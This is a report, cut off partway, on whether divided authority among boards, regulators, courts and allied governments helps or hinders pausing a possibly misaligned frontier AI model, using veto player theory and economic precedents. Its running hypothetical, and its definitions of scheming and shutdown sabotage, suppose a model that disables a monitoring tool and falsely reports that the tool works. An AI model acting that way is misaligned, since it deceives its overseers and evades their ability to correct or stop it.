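# Veto Players and Frontier AI: Does Divided Authority Help or Hinder a Pause?

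## The question and the basic terms

This report is about whether divided authority makes it easier or harder to stop an artificial intelligence model that shows signs of pursuing goals nobody gave it. Decisions about the most capable models rarely belong to one body. A company's board, a regulator, the courts and the governments of allied countries may each have some say over whether a model goes on sale, keeps running or comes off the market. Political scientists have long studied divided authority in legislatures and coalition governments, mainly using veto player theory to work out when such systems can change course. Related work on polycentric governance deals with systems in which several centres of authority can each act.

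Suppose a company has sold access to a model for two months when its engineers find in the logs that the model switched off a monitoring tool and then reported that the tool was working. The engineers cannot yet tell whether the cause is a hidden goal or a bug. The company's board can take the model off the public market. The national regulator's approval was required before release, but the regulator cannot recall the model. A court can order the company to restore service if a customer sues and wins. An allied government runs its tax office on a separate copy, and by contract nobody may switch that copy off without that government's agreement.

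All four have authority over the model, but it is not obvious who can stop it. Actual proposals have the same problem. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complain that American lawmakers want "kill switches" for AI without making clear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Part of the difficulty is vocabulary.

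### Models, warnings and stops

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Which models qualify changes as the technology improves, so lawmakers tend to use a measurable threshold instead. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the US House that July, would cover systems developed using more than $100 million worth of computing power at cloud prices. It would also require the Secretary of Homeland Security to update the definition every year.

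A misalignment warning is evidence, from testing or use, that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. It is not proof, and it may stay ambiguous for a long time. The worst case for an investigator is scheming, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes as the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. A model that schemes well leaves few clear traces, so the people who must decide what to do about it may be arguing over a few unusual logs.

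The Kill Switch bill is narrower. It defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as a model pursuing an unintended goal outside structured testing, and its other triggers, such as sabotaging a shutdown instruction, also apply only outside such testing. A developer who caught a model sabotaging its own shutdown in a controlled test would have a misalignment warning, but not an incident that would allow the Secretary to issue an order. Much of the evidence available before release comes from such tests.

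Release means making a model available to people outside the company that built it. Internal use means running it only inside that company. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, stress that models in internal use already perform tasks and produce value rather than serving as prototypes, often with fewer safeguards than the public version and with permissions that outsiders never get, such as the ability to change code or start training runs. A regulator who blocks a release therefore does not necessarily stop the model from being used. In the example above, the board could take the model off the market and still have it write the company's software the next day.

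The word "deployment" blurs this difference. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts and concluded that "deploy" could cover more than public release in most of them, though courts may not read them that way. Kwon and Casper found that a proposed federal act would allow enforcement only once a company releases a system externally, while laws in California and New York mention internal use but make duties depend on undefined terms such as "extensively."

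A pause temporarily halts training or further release, while a withdrawal removes a model that is already in use. The Kill Switch bill lists several milder measures: slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities, suspending it, or moving the work that depends on it to an earlier version. A company under a shutdown order would have to preserve the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that define the model, so that it could be switched back on later.

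In public debate, "pause" often means something much larger than one company's decision to wait. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, an essay from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, describes the serious version of the proposal as a conditional slowdown in frontier AI, triggered by agreed risk thresholds and verified among the few actors able to build it. A company can pause its own work without asking anyone, but a joint pause of this kind needs the cooperation of rivals.

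### Veto players

The political scientist George Tsebelis developed the idea of the veto player to compare governments that older categories treated separately, such as the American presidential system and the coalition cabinets of western Europe. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defines a veto player as an individual or collective actor who must agree before the status quo can change. He keeps this definition in *Veto Players* (2002), which sets out the full theory. The definition gives a veto player only the power to preserve the status quo. The status quo can be replaced only by an alternative that every veto player prefers to it, and Tsebelis calls the set of such alternatives the winset. The theory also assumes, as Ganghof (2003) notes of this literature in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, that an actor with a veto will block policies that go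 against its interests.

An actor that can delay a decision but not block it is not a veto player. The British House of Lords can delay a bill, but the Commons can eventually overrule the Lords, so Tsebelis does not count them. By the same test, a regulator who can delay a release by at most thirty days is not a veto player over that release. The test suits legislation, where a month seldom matters, but it fits AI less well because thirty days could matter a great deal to people deciding what to do about a model that may be misbehaving.

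Tsebelis distinguishes two main types of veto player. Institutional veto players are those that a constitution names, such as the US president, House and Senate. Partisan veto players are the parties in a governing coalition. No constitution gives a small coalition party a veto, and a government with votes to spare could formally ignore it, but the party can leave and force the formation of a new government. For a frontier model, the institutional veto players are the bodies that have the right to refuse under a statute or company charter. The closest equivalent to a partisan veto player might be an investor, or a group of senior researchers, whom the chief executive could not risk losing.

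Tsebelis also mentions courts, armies, interest groups and well-placed individuals as possible veto players, but sets them aside to compare many countries at once. Tsebelis adds that anyone studying a single case has to identify all the relevant veto players. That requirement applies to a study of one company's decision about one model.

Veto players may also be single or collective. The US president is a single veto player, while each chamber of Congress is a collective one that decides by majority. The number of veto players in a collective body depends on whether its majorities shift. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) gives the example of a parliament of five equal parties. If any three of them can combine to pass a law, the parliament is one collective veto player and no party has a veto, because the others can always find a different partner. If the same three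 parties always govern together, each of the three can block, so there are three veto players instead of one. In the same way, a director on a five-member company board has no veto while majorities shift, but gains one by joining a fixed bloc of three that acts only when all three agree.

The voting rule matters as much for governments. The member states of what is now the European Union long made decisions unanimously, so every government was a veto player. The Single European Act, which Tsebelis says was signed in 1987, introduced qualified majority voting and turned the governments into one collective veto player. Hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and the single market was complete within five years. So knowing that allied governments have a say is of little use without knowing the voting rule.

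The number of veto players also depends on the issue. Germany's upper chamber can veto laws that concern federalism but has no veto over many others, so the country has two institutional veto players on some issues and one on others. In the monitoring logs example, the regulator is a veto player over the release but has no part in the withdrawal.

### Four kinds of power

People use "veto" for several quite different powers over an AI model, and the confusion affects the argument.

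**Consent before release.** The company may not release the model until some body agrees, so that body can keep the model off the market by doing nothing. The regulator's licence in the example is a power of this kind. *Check Before Launch*, from the American think tank Third Way, mentions another, a government "standing veto" over which models reach the market.

**Consent before a stop** means that nobody may halt the model, or a particular use of it, until some body agrees. The allied government has this power over the copy in its tax office. This too is a veto in Tsebelis's sense, but the status quo is a running model, so the holder can keep it running by doing nothing. Few laws would describe such a power openly. It is more likely to arise where a shutdown order needs several signatures, or where a court can undo one. Tsebelis treats requiring the courts to agree to a law as equivalent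 to adding another chamber to the legislature. A court that can only reverse a stop afterwards fits this comparison less well, since the model may be off for weeks before the judges rule, but the stop can last only if they let it stand.

**Stop power** is the power of one body, acting alone, to halt a release or a running model. The board has this power over the public service. The Kill Switch bill would give it to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who could order a shutdown after a covered incident. The company could ask for reconsideration but would have to comply in the meantime.

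Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) want to keep AI research out of weapons. In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, they use "institutional veto power" to mean a formal authority to halt the further use or distribution of research when a credible risk of weaponisation appears, which is very like stop power. That is ordinary English, but anyone who applies Tsebelis's results to this kind of veto will get them backwards. Each additional veto player in Tsebelis's sense can only make change harder or leave it as hard as before, whereas each additional body with stop power adds one more way to halt a running model. Before release the two powers can look alike, since either may keep a model off the market. But if a body is slow, distracted or undecided, a model that needs its consent stays unreleased, while a model that it would have to stop is released.

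**Advice.** The body has a right to comment on a decision, or to hear of it beforehand, but cannot block it. Under the Kill Switch bill, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could block the order. Advice can still change minds, particularly when the adviser knows something the decision-maker does not. A few words can determine whether a legal text requires advice or consent. If the contract with the allied government said "in consultation with" instead of "with the agreement of", that government would lose its veto over the tax office's copy and keep only the right to be consulted.

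A single body may hold several of these powers, and it may hold them on paper without being able to use them.

### Two claims about divided authority

The hopeful claim is that divided authority prevents reckless release, in which a company releases a model while a serious misalignment warning remains unresolved. Tsebelis traces this reasoning to Montesquieu, who wanted each part of a legislature to be able to veto the other, and to Madison, who thought that two chambers were less likely to join in a bad scheme the more they differed. A company that needs revenue and a regulator that does not are unlikely to make the same mistake for the same reason.

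The worry is that divided authority prevents decisive shutdown, meaning a halt that comes soon after the warning and holds. This also has a precedent in political science. Tsebelis argues that a system with many dissimilar veto players, like that of the United States, would be quite unsuited to setting interest rates because they have to change quickly. He says this is why politicians give the job to an independent central bank. Stopping a model that may be working against its operators seems at least as urgent as changing an interest rate.

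Both claims can be true of the same institutions, because a veto protects the status quo. Before a model is released, one refusal keeps it from the public, and after release, one refusal keeps it available to millions of users, even if nobody's attitude to risk has changed. Tsebelis makes the general point that people who like the status quo will like institutions that preserve it and people who dislike it will not, and is surprised that others so often overlook something so close to a tautology. Two observers can therefore agree on how a set of institutions works and still disagree about whether it is safe, because one is thinking of an unreleased model and the other of a model already in use.

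Anyone whose consent is needed for a release can pause it beforehand by withholding that consent, but pausing a training run already under way requires someone to act.

Both claims leave open whether the blocked decision would have been wrong. If the logs record a bug, the allied government's refusal keeps a tax office open and harms no one. One claim can also be true without the other. Both are most likely to hold where the same bodies must consent to a release and to a stop, but a legislature or a company could require three signatures to release a model and one to halt it, or the reverse. Three signatures also offer little protection if all three signatories are eager to release.

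## Veto players: why number, distance and cohesion matter

Three signatories restrain one another only if they want different things, so a theory of divided authority has to describe what each of them wants. In Tsebelis's spatial model, each veto player has an ideal point, the policy it would choose if it decided alone, and prefers policies closer to that point. Tsebelis concluded that policy change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows, as their positions move apart and, under majority rule, as the members of each collective player agree more closely.

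### Three players on one scale

Suppose that a company's board, a national regulator and an allied government must all agree to any change in the restrictions on an AI model already in use. The restrictions are measured on a scale from 0 (none) to 100 (complete shutdown). The status quo is 20, which might mean some usage limits and routine logging. The allied government runs its tax office on the model and wants only slightly tighter rules, so its ideal point is 30. The board's ideal point is 60 and the regulator's is 70.

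Each player will accept any policy closer to its ideal point than the status quo is. Ganghof shows that a player with ideal point *x* facing a status quo *q* therefore accepts policies between *q* and 2*x* − *q*. The government's ideal point is 10 points from the status quo, so it accepts anything between 20 and 40. The board accepts anything between 20 and 100, and the regulator's range would run to 120 if the scale went that far. The winset is the overlap of the three ranges, 20 to 40. When all the players want to move in the same direction, the one who wants to move least sets the limit. If the regulator became more worried and moved from 70 to 95, the winset would still end at 40.

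The core runs from the lowest ideal point to the highest, here from 30 to 70. Once a policy is inside that range, the three cannot agree to change it, because a move in either direction takes it further from somebody's ideal point. The status quo of 20 is outside the core, so they can agree to change it. They might first move only to 25, but all three would still want tighter rules and could agree again, until the policy reached at least 30. They would never agree to go past 40.

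Greater distance between veto players widens the core. Two players at 30 and 70 lock in any policy between them, a range of 40 points, while five players spread between 60 and 70 lock in only 10. From a status quo of 20, the five could agree on anything short of a full shutdown, whereas the two could get no further than 40. An arrangement with five signatures can therefore be much easier to tighten than one with two, which is why Tsebelis warns that counting veto players may mislead. He also points out that many veto players who are far apart will keep the status quo in place, but having few only makes change possible, since they may not want any.

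### Adding a fourth player

Now suppose an insurer with an ideal point of 50 must also consent. It accepts anything from 20 to 80. That range contains everything the others could agree on, so the winset is still 20 to 40. The insurer is called an absorbed veto player because it can refuse, but its veto doesn't change the winset.

An absorbed player cannot block anything that the others all want, wherever the status quo is. A player prefers a new policy to the status quo whenever its ideal point lies on the new policy's side of the midpoint between the two. If the government at 30 and the regulator at 70 are both on that side, any player between them must be too. Tsebelis proves the same result for policies with several dimensions, using a plane through the midpoint to divide the players in favour from those against.

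A fourth player at 90 would also leave the winset unchanged from a status quo of 20, so its veto would not hinder a tightening. But if restrictions stood at 80, the original three would all want to loosen them, and the fourth player would block any loosening.

An investor with a veto and an ideal point of 15 would prevent any change. The investor wants slightly looser rules and accepts only policies between 10 and 20, which the other three bodies reject because they all want more restriction. The core now runs from 15 to 70 and includes the status quo. The investor's ideal point is only 5 points from the current policy, closer than anyone else's, but that is enough to block the other three.

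Absorption depends on positions, so it can change while the legal rules stay the same. When the French president belongs to the same camp as the parliamentary majority, the need for his signature on government ordinances hardly matters. When President Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign, and the majority had to pass the same measures as ordinary laws, over which he had no veto. Likewise, an allied government's consent to a pause might be a formality under one prime minister, but the next might refuse and block the pause.

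Tsebelis builds this into his counting rules. After listing the institutional and partisan veto players, a researcher finishes by removing any that the others absorb.

### Boards that disagree

So far the board has had a single ideal point of 60, but a board has several members. Suppose it has five directors, with ideal points at 22, 28, 60, 75 and 90. If they decide by simple majority, the middle director is decisive, and the board behaves like one person at 60. If the company's charter requires four votes out of five, the director at 28 becomes decisive, because any tightening needs the vote of at least one of the two lowest directors, and the one at 22 is even more reluctant. The board then accepts nothing above 36, and it replaces the allied government as the main obstacle.

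The change in the voting rule would have little effect on a more united board. With directors at 56, 58, 60, 62 and 64, a four-fifths requirement lowers the most the board will accept from 100 to 96. Tsebelis calls the gap between the middle member and the member whose vote completes the larger majority a measure of cohesion. A demanding voting rule constrains a body less when its members are more cohesive.

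Under simple majority rule, cohesion has the opposite effect when a decision has more than one dimension, such as how tightly to restrict the model and how much to tell the public. A divided body has many possible majorities, and some of them may accept a change that the typical member would refuse. Tsebelis finds that the winset of such a body fits inside a circle of radius *d* + 2*r*, where *d* is the distance from the body's centre to the status quo and *r* measures how scattered the members are. This circle is slightly wider than that of a single player at the centre. He uses this to explain why Bill Clinton's ambitious healthcare plan failed while small changes later passed. Three individuals in the positions of the House, the Senate and the president could not have agreed on any change, but because the two chambers were only loosely united, small changes were still possible.

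When a rule requires a majority of all members, absences also raise the share of those present who must vote yes. If a third of the members are away, three-quarters of those present must agree, and if half are away, the vote has to be unanimous. Tsebelis notes that the leaders of the European Parliament concentrated floor votes on Wednesdays because of this problem. On a five-member company board that needs three votes to act, each of three directors would have a veto if conflicts of interest kept the other two from voting.

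### Who writes the proposal

The players in the first example can agree on anything from 20 to 40, but they do not all want the same part of that range. If the allied government can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it proposes 30, its ideal point, and the others accept because they prefer 30 to 20. If the regulator makes the offer, it proposes 40, or slightly less so that the government has a reason to agree. The choice of proposer therefore moves the outcome by about 10 points. It would matter more if the winset were larger, and would not matter if the winset were empty.

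Tsebelis traces the difference between proposing and refusing to Livy, who wrote that the tribunes of the Roman plebs could not share in government while they had only a veto and their opponents held executive power. A regulator that can approve or reject a company's safety plan but cannot write one is in a similar position. In the example, the regulator is the most worried of the three, and it would have to accept a rule of 30 from the least worried if the only alternative were 20.

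### After a warning

If a pause is at 60 on the scale, the three original players cannot agree on it before any warning, because the allied government will accept nothing above 40. For all of them to prefer a pause to the status quo, every ideal point must be above 40, the midpoint between the status quo at 20 and the pause at 60. Agreement on a full shutdown would require every ideal point to be above 60.

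The engineers now find logs suggesting that the model disabled a monitoring tool. What happens next depends on whom the logs persuade.

| Situation | Ideal points | Winset | Can they agree on a pause at 60? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 30, 60, 70 | 20 to 40 | No |
| The warning moves only the board and regulator | 30, 80, 95 | 20 to 40 | No |
| The warning moves everyone by 15 points | 45, 75, 85 | 20 to 70 | Yes |
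| The same shift, with the investor who began at 15 | 30, 45, 75, 85 | 20 to 40 | No |

Further alarming people who are already alarmed achieves nothing, because evidence helps only if it reaches the most reluctant veto player. An investigator with limited time would do well to find out who that is. In the last row, the warning ends the investor's blanket opposition to tightening, but a pause is still out of reach.

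Even in the third row, a pause is possible but not certain. With the same warning and the same preferences, the result depends on who writes the proposal. If the allied government writes it, it will offer 45, its new ideal point, and the board and regulator will accept that rather than stay at 20. If the board writes it, the result will be close to 70.

These examples assume that evidence can move an ideal point, a question Tsebelis largely leaves aside. He takes preferences as fixed, which Ganghof thinks causes problems when a shock occurs. People rank policies partly by what they want to happen and partly by what they believe each policy will do, and a shock can change those beliefs without changing their goals.

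Ganghof's example is taxation. After the American tax reform of 1986, other rich countries came under pressure to lower their own rates, and the political scientists Mark Hallerberg and Scott Basinger found that countries with more than one veto player cut them less. Tsebelis took this as support for his theory. Yet the Labor governments of Australia and New Zealand made large cuts although they did not favour tax reductions for the rich in principle. Ganghof argues that finance ministers must have changed their minds about what high tax rates would do. If beliefs converged across countries, they may also have converged among the veto players within each country, in which case the number of players would hardly matter. Australia supports his point because it made large cuts even though its Senate was an additional veto player, which the comparison had overlooked.

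The board, the regulator and the allied government may likewise all want to avoid a disaster and keep the tax office working, and disagree only about whether the logs show a hidden goal or a bug. Strong evidence could quickly lead them to agree, but ambiguous evidence probably would not, because people tend to interpret it in the way that suits them. Ganghof suggests that being inside or outside the government may affect a player's beliefs in this way.

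The core also means that divided authority can protect a stop that one body has already made. Suppose that after the warning, with ideal points at 45, 75 and 85, an official with stop power raises the restrictions to 80 without asking anyone. If all three veto players must agree to reverse the order, it will stand, because the regulator at 85 will refuse to loosen it. A complete shutdown at 100 would be less secure because all three would prefer something milder, though the regulator would accept nothing below 70, which is still stricter than a pause. Tsebelis similarly argues that American courts could make changes as large as school desegregation because the other branches were too divided to overrule them. Divided authority gives no such protection if any single body can cancel the order.

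### Evidence from financial crises

In a financial crisis, governments have to decide quickly, on poor information, whether to close institutions that may be failing. MacIntyre (2001), in *Institutions and Investors*, compared Thailand, the Philippines, Malaysia and Indonesia during the Asian crisis of 1997. Their economies were similar in many ways, and the standard warning signs in 1996 were not clearly worse in the countries that later suffered most. MacIntyre counted the veto players in each political system and compared how much damage each country suffered, measured by changes in investment, capital inflows and economic growth between 1996 and 1998.

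Thailand had at least six veto players, because its coalition governments typically contained six or more parties and a prime minister who overrode one of them risked the government's collapse. The Philippines had three, the president and two chambers of Congress, and its Supreme Court occasionally acted as a fourth. Malaysia had only the ruling coalition and Indonesia only President Suharto. MacIntyre left out Malaysia's smaller coalition parties and Indonesia's legislature on grounds much like Tsebelis's absorption rule. The Philippines suffered least, Thailand and Malaysia did much worse, and Indonesia, whose economy shrank by 13 percent in 1998, did worst.

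The Thai case resembles a failed withdrawal. In March 1997 the finance minister and the central bank governor gave ten weak finance companies sixty days to raise more capital. Several senior members of the government had interests in some of these companies and blocked the plan, and the central bank gave the companies money to keep them operating. In June a new finance minister suspended sixteen companies, but the second-largest party in the coalition prevented their closure. By late July, emergency loans to the sixteen had reached 430 billion baht, about a tenth of Thailand's annual output.

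Malaysia had the opposite problem. Prime Minister Mahathir rejected austerity and announced a fund to support share prices. In December 1997 his finance minister, Anwar Ibrahim, announced an 18 percent budget cut and a much stricter policy. Within months Mahathir was undermining it, and in 1998 he reversed course, imposed controls on capital and dismissed Anwar. Nobody outside the party leadership could stop these changes. MacIntyre concludes that the risk to investors follows a U-shaped curve. It is high when there are very few veto players, because policy is erratic, and when there are very many, because policy is stuck.

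Similarly, an official who can shut down an AI model alone may also be able to restart it alone, perhaps a week later under pressure from its customers. A decisive shutdown has to last, and the Malaysian case is a warning that it may not.

But the curve is based on four countries, and only the Philippines falls in its favourable middle. MacIntyre acknowledges that such a small sample cannot demonstrate anything strongly. The Philippines also had some economic advantages over Thailand. It had returned to international capital markets only in 1993, and its private sector had not built up heavy short-term foreign debt.

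Another problem with using the Philippine case to argue for three veto players is that many of the quick decisions there did not need the agreement of all three. President Ramos could order a 25 percent cut in most departmental spending because the law required him to ask Congress only if he wanted to spend more. The central bank tightened its supervision of banks under powers that the legislature had already delegated. The measures that did need wide agreement were late and messy. An income tax reform was not finished until December 1997, and the Supreme Court struck down a law deregulating the oil industry in the middle of the crisis. It seems to me that the case supports letting one body take certain urgent steps alone at least as well as it supports having three veto players.

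The Thai politicians MacIntyre studied mostly blocked measures that would have hurt them or their backers. Delay can also arise even when everyone would rather end the crisis. In *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, Alesina and Drazen (1991) explain why governments put off the tax increases or spending cuts needed to end a large deficit. They describe a war of attrition in which each group tries to outlast the others, because the first to give in will bear a disproportionate share of the cost.

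An invented example shows why waiting can be rational. Two companies sell access to the same troubled AI model, and both would rather withdraw it than keep selling it indefinitely. Whoever agrees first must compensate most of the customers, at a cost of 8, while the other pays only 2. Each company also loses 1 in trust for every week of delay. A company that waits another week loses 1 for a chance to save 6, so it should wait as long as it thinks the other has more than a one-in-six chance of giving in that week. Both may keep waiting for months on this reasoning. The winset does not show this problem, because both companies already prefer withdrawal to the status quo.

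A rule that settled the compensation in advance would remove much of the reason to wait. More evidence of danger would also help, but only by increasing the losses from delay. If a company lost 3 instead of 1 for each week of delay, it would hold out only if it saw at least an even chance of the other giving in.

Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006) later used the war of attrition to guide *Who Adjusts and When?*, a statistical study of a very large sample of countries. They found that governments were more likely to bring deficits or inflation under control during a crisis, soon after taking office, and when the executive faced fewer constraints. This supports the worry that divided authority delays action, and it rests on a far broader base than MacIntyre's four cases. It does not really contradict him, because Alesina and colleagues studied when governments act, while he was concerned with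 whether investors could trust the action to last.

One of their results does not fit well with a simple count of veto players. They class presidential systems among the "strong" governments that are more likely to stabilise, although a president and a separately elected legislature usually make at least two veto players. One possible reason, also seen in the Philippines, is that a president can do some things without the legislature. If so, the number of bodies that must consent to a law is a poor measure of how fast a government can respond to an emergency.

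### Who counts, and what do they want?

More broadly, Ganghof complains that veto player explanations are too easy to produce after the event. If a reform fails, a researcher can usually find somebody who opposed it and call that person a veto player. If a supposedly powerful government makes concessions, the researcher can split it into several players. Ganghof describes a study of British pension reform that split the government in this way, and suggests that the government may simply have learned that its original plan would be costly.

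MacIntyre counts only bodies with a formal right to block a decision as veto players, which leaves out business groups, student movements and armies. He does not deny that these groups have influence, but he argues that nobody can specify informal veto players before they have used their power, so researchers who included them could too easily adjust the list to fit the result.

That rule is sensible for comparing countries, but it can miss important players when applied to a single AI model. The company might depend on one cloud provider or a few senior engineers, who would not appear on a formal list. A reasonable compromise is to include informal players too, as long as the analyst names them before the decision and explains why each could block it. An analyst who named the cloud provider only after the pause had failed would make the mistake that worries both Ganghof and MacIntyre.

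Preferences are harder to observe than legal powers. Researchers often infer them from behaviour and then use them to explain the same behaviour. Tsebelis tried to avoid this circular reasoning in a study of European labour laws, where he used experts' placements of parties on a general left-right scale. He found that more divided governments passed fewer significant laws. Ganghof points out that the effect was modest, about one law fewer for the most divided government than for a single-party one. The result was also no longer statistically significant without four unusual governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom.

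Ganghof's deeper objection is that a party's place on a left-right scale may be a poor guide to its view of a particular labour law. If the study had found no effect, its readers would probably have blamed the scale and kept the theory. He concludes that Tsebelis's work may be better treated as a coherent framework than as a theory that such tests can refute. I think he is right, and this limits what we can conclude from the worked examples. They correctly show what follows from a set of positions, but not whether anyone can learn those positions in the week after a warning.

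Absorption is especially easy to assume too soon. Tsebelis argues that courts often add no constraint because politicians choose judges whose views they know. Ganghof offers German tax law as a counterexample. Politicians and constitutional judges both believed in taxing different kinds of income equally, but the politicians also had to consider budgets and elections, and they kept choosing unequal taxes. The judges had only to decide what was legally defensible, so the court became an important veto player despite the shared principle. Similarly, a company's directors and the safety committee they appoint may agree that safety comes first but disagree about a particular release, because only the directors have to manage the company's finances.

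Ganghof also questions whether a player will accept every small improvement. An opposition party may reject a compromise it likes if the government would get the credit. His "sacrifice ratio" is the greatest distance a player will accept between a new policy and its ideal point, divided by the distance between the status quo and that ideal point. Tsebelis assumes a ratio of 1. In the first worked example, the allied government is 10 points from the status quo, so it accepts policies up to 10 points from its ideal. If its ministers feared blame for disrupting the tax office and had a ratio of 0.6, they would accept only policies between 24 and 36. They would accept a pause at 60 only if their ratio exceeded 3. The ratio can rise above 1 when, for example, a junior coalition partner accepts a policy it dislikes to stay in office, but a ratio of 3 would require a large sacrifice.

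### Vetoes that nobody uses

The opposite problem for the theory is that veto players often let proposals pass. *Why Don't Veto Players Use Their Power?* (König and Junge, 2009) examined 48 European Commission proposals to member state governments. Experts had rated each government's position on each disputed issue from 0 to 100 and estimated how much the government cared about it. König and Junge used these figures to predict every vote, then checked the official records. Of the 719 votes, the spatial model predicted that 176 would be against, but only 14 were.

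The gap is most striking where the rules required unanimity, so that one government could have defeated a proposal by itself. The model predicted 47 No votes in those cases, but there were none. The experts' project had deliberately selected proposals that caused some controversy, yet all 48 eventually passed.

Part of the explanation is that the Commission chooses what to propose. A proposal that is certain to fail may never reach a vote, and most of the governments with a known position wanted change in the direction the Commission favoured. This is compatible with Tsebelis, since a veto can shape a proposal without anyone casting it. He describes French parliamentary majorities copying the Constitutional Court's exact wording into their laws so that the Court would not strike them down. Kaeding and Stack (2016), in *A dearth of legislative vetoes*, also found that the member governments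 and the European Parliament had very rarely used their right to block the Commission's secondary legislation. Similarly, an AI regulator might never refuse a release because companies withhold their riskiest models, or because it approves everything.

Anticipation cannot explain all of König and Junge's results, because some governments still preferred the status quo to the proposal. The other explanation is vote trading, in which a government accepts a law it dislikes in return for support on one it wants. König and Junge simulated trades by linking proposals from the same policy area or the same period, and found that linking only a few sharply raised predicted support. Random combinations of invented preferences did not have this effect. The simulations show that beneficial trades were available, but König and Junge did not observe governments making them.

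Tsebelis had left such trades out on purpose. He accepts that they happen, but argues that once a theory allows promises on other issues, almost any outcome becomes acceptable to everyone and systematic analysis becomes impossible. That is a fair defence of a theory meant to compare many countries, but a weaker one when the aim is to predict a single decision, because bargaining could change the result in the first example. Moving from 20 to a pause at 60 takes the policy 20 points further from the allied government's ideal, but 40 points closer to both the board's and the regulator's. If the points stand for something like money, the board and the regulator could easily compensate the government, perhaps by paying for a backup system at the tax office.

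Trading can therefore break a deadlock that would be hopeless under the basic spatial model, but it takes time and requires other things to trade. European governments meet constantly, with many proposals under discussion and committees to settle their disputes, and a single law can still take more than a year. A board and a foreign ministry that have never negotiated before, and have two days to decide what a few strange logs mean, are much more likely to be stuck with the winset they started with.

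## The default: what happens when no one agrees

If the board and the foreign ministry run out of time before they agree, the model continues as before. This is the default, the result when the bodies involved reach no decision. Nobody has to choose or defend it, and anyone with a veto can preserve it by blocking a change.

Releasing a model reverses the default. Suppose that the board, the regulator and the allied government judge models independently, and that each has a 70 percent chance of recognising a dangerous one. If all three must consent to a release, a dangerous model has about a 3 percent chance of reaching the market, because all three would have to miss the danger. If all three must also consent to a withdrawal, a dangerous model already on the market has a 66 percent chance of staying there, because any one of them can keep it there by missing the danger. Each body is as likely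 to recognise the danger as it was before the release. If one body decided alone, both figures would be 30 percent.

The gap is smaller if the three bodies rely on the same test results, because they will then tend to be right or wrong together. It would disappear only if they always reached the same verdict.

### One model from training to general release

The default also changes at other points in a model's life. Before training starts, somebody has to approve the budget and reserve the computers, so the default is that no model exists. Once training begins, the default is that it continues, and the model is finished a few months later unless someone intervenes. A pause at this stage is a fairly small setback because developers save copies of the model during training and can resume from the latest one. The main losses are the research team's time and the money spent on idle computers.

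Three hundred engineers at the company then start using the model to write and test software. Usually no outside body has had to consent to this, because of the gaps in the law that Kwon and Casper found. By default, the engineers keep using the model. A head of engineering who had no strong view about pausing the training run may now have a deadline that depends on the model.

The next stage is a limited release, in which forty businesses try the model for three months under contracts that let the developer cut them off at a day's notice. Unless somebody decides to widen or extend the trial, it stays limited to those businesses and ends after three months. A misalignment warning is easiest to act on at this stage because the company can let the trial run out.

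After general release, the model stays on sale unless someone withdraws it. Two million people use it, 6,000 businesses have built products on it, and the allied government uses it to run its tax office. The company earns $20 million a week from it.

Of these users, only the allied government has a veto over a withdrawal. The others can complain, lobby, sue and take their money elsewhere, which changes what the board and the regulator want.

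Revenue alone can change the board's decision. Suppose a hidden goal would eventually cost the company $500 million if the model stayed in use. Halting the model for five weeks would avoid that loss, but would cost $5 million during the limited release and $100 million after general release. A board that wanted only to minimise the company's losses would halt the model during the limited release if it saw more than a 1 percent chance of a hidden goal, but after general release only if it saw more than a 20 percent chance. If the board estimated a 10 percent chance from the logs, it would halt the model during the limited release but keep it on sale after general release.

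General release also increases the harm a misaligned model could do, which ought to make the board more cautious. But much of that harm would fall on outsiders, while the company would bear all the lost revenue. The board's threshold will therefore tend to rise unless the company has to pay for the damage to others.

### How the fallback shapes a bargain

Defaults matter even when people reach agreement, because each side compares an offer with what it would get if there were no agreement. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) modelled this for votes on public spending. In their model, an official who wants the largest possible budget proposes a figure, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level, usually set by law.

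Suppose the deciding voter wants to spend 50 and prefers whichever option is closer to that. If the fallback is 40, the voter will accept any budget up to 60. If the fallback is zero, the voter will accept up to 100, because even twice the ideal budget is no worse than having no school. A rule that forbids any spending without the voters' consent therefore gives the official a more powerful threat, even though it seems to protect taxpayers. Romer and Rosenthal proved that when the fallback is below what the median voter wants, lowering it can raise the approved budget but never reduce it. They also give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge, where voters will approve more for a new bridge the worse the old one is.

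The model assumes that the official knows exactly what voters will accept and that there is only one vote. Real voters might reject the first proposal, hoping for a better one. Still, a policy change in Oregon supports the main result. Before 1987, the fallback for school operating budgets there was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed each district at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that the safety net sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

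The same reasoning explains why a regulator loses bargaining power when a model goes on sale. On the earlier scale, where 0 means no restrictions and 100 a complete shutdown, an unreleased model is at 100. A regulator whose ideal point is 70 would accept restrictions as light as 40 rather than keep the model off the market. A company that wants only 20 must therefore offer 40. After release, 40 becomes the fallback. If a warning then moves the regulator's ideal point to 90, the company doesn't need to make another offer, because restrictions stay at 40 without a new agreement.

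### The withdrawal of Makena

Drug regulation shows how much work it can take to overcome a default. In February 2011, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one. The FDA used accelerated approval, which allows a drug for a serious condition to go on sale based on early evidence, normally on condition that the maker runs a further trial to confirm the benefit. The first trial had found fewer births before 37 weeks, which the FDA judged reasonably likely to mean healthier babies. The confirmatory trial, which had nearly four times as many participants, failed in 2019. It found no significant effect on either premature birth or the babies' health.

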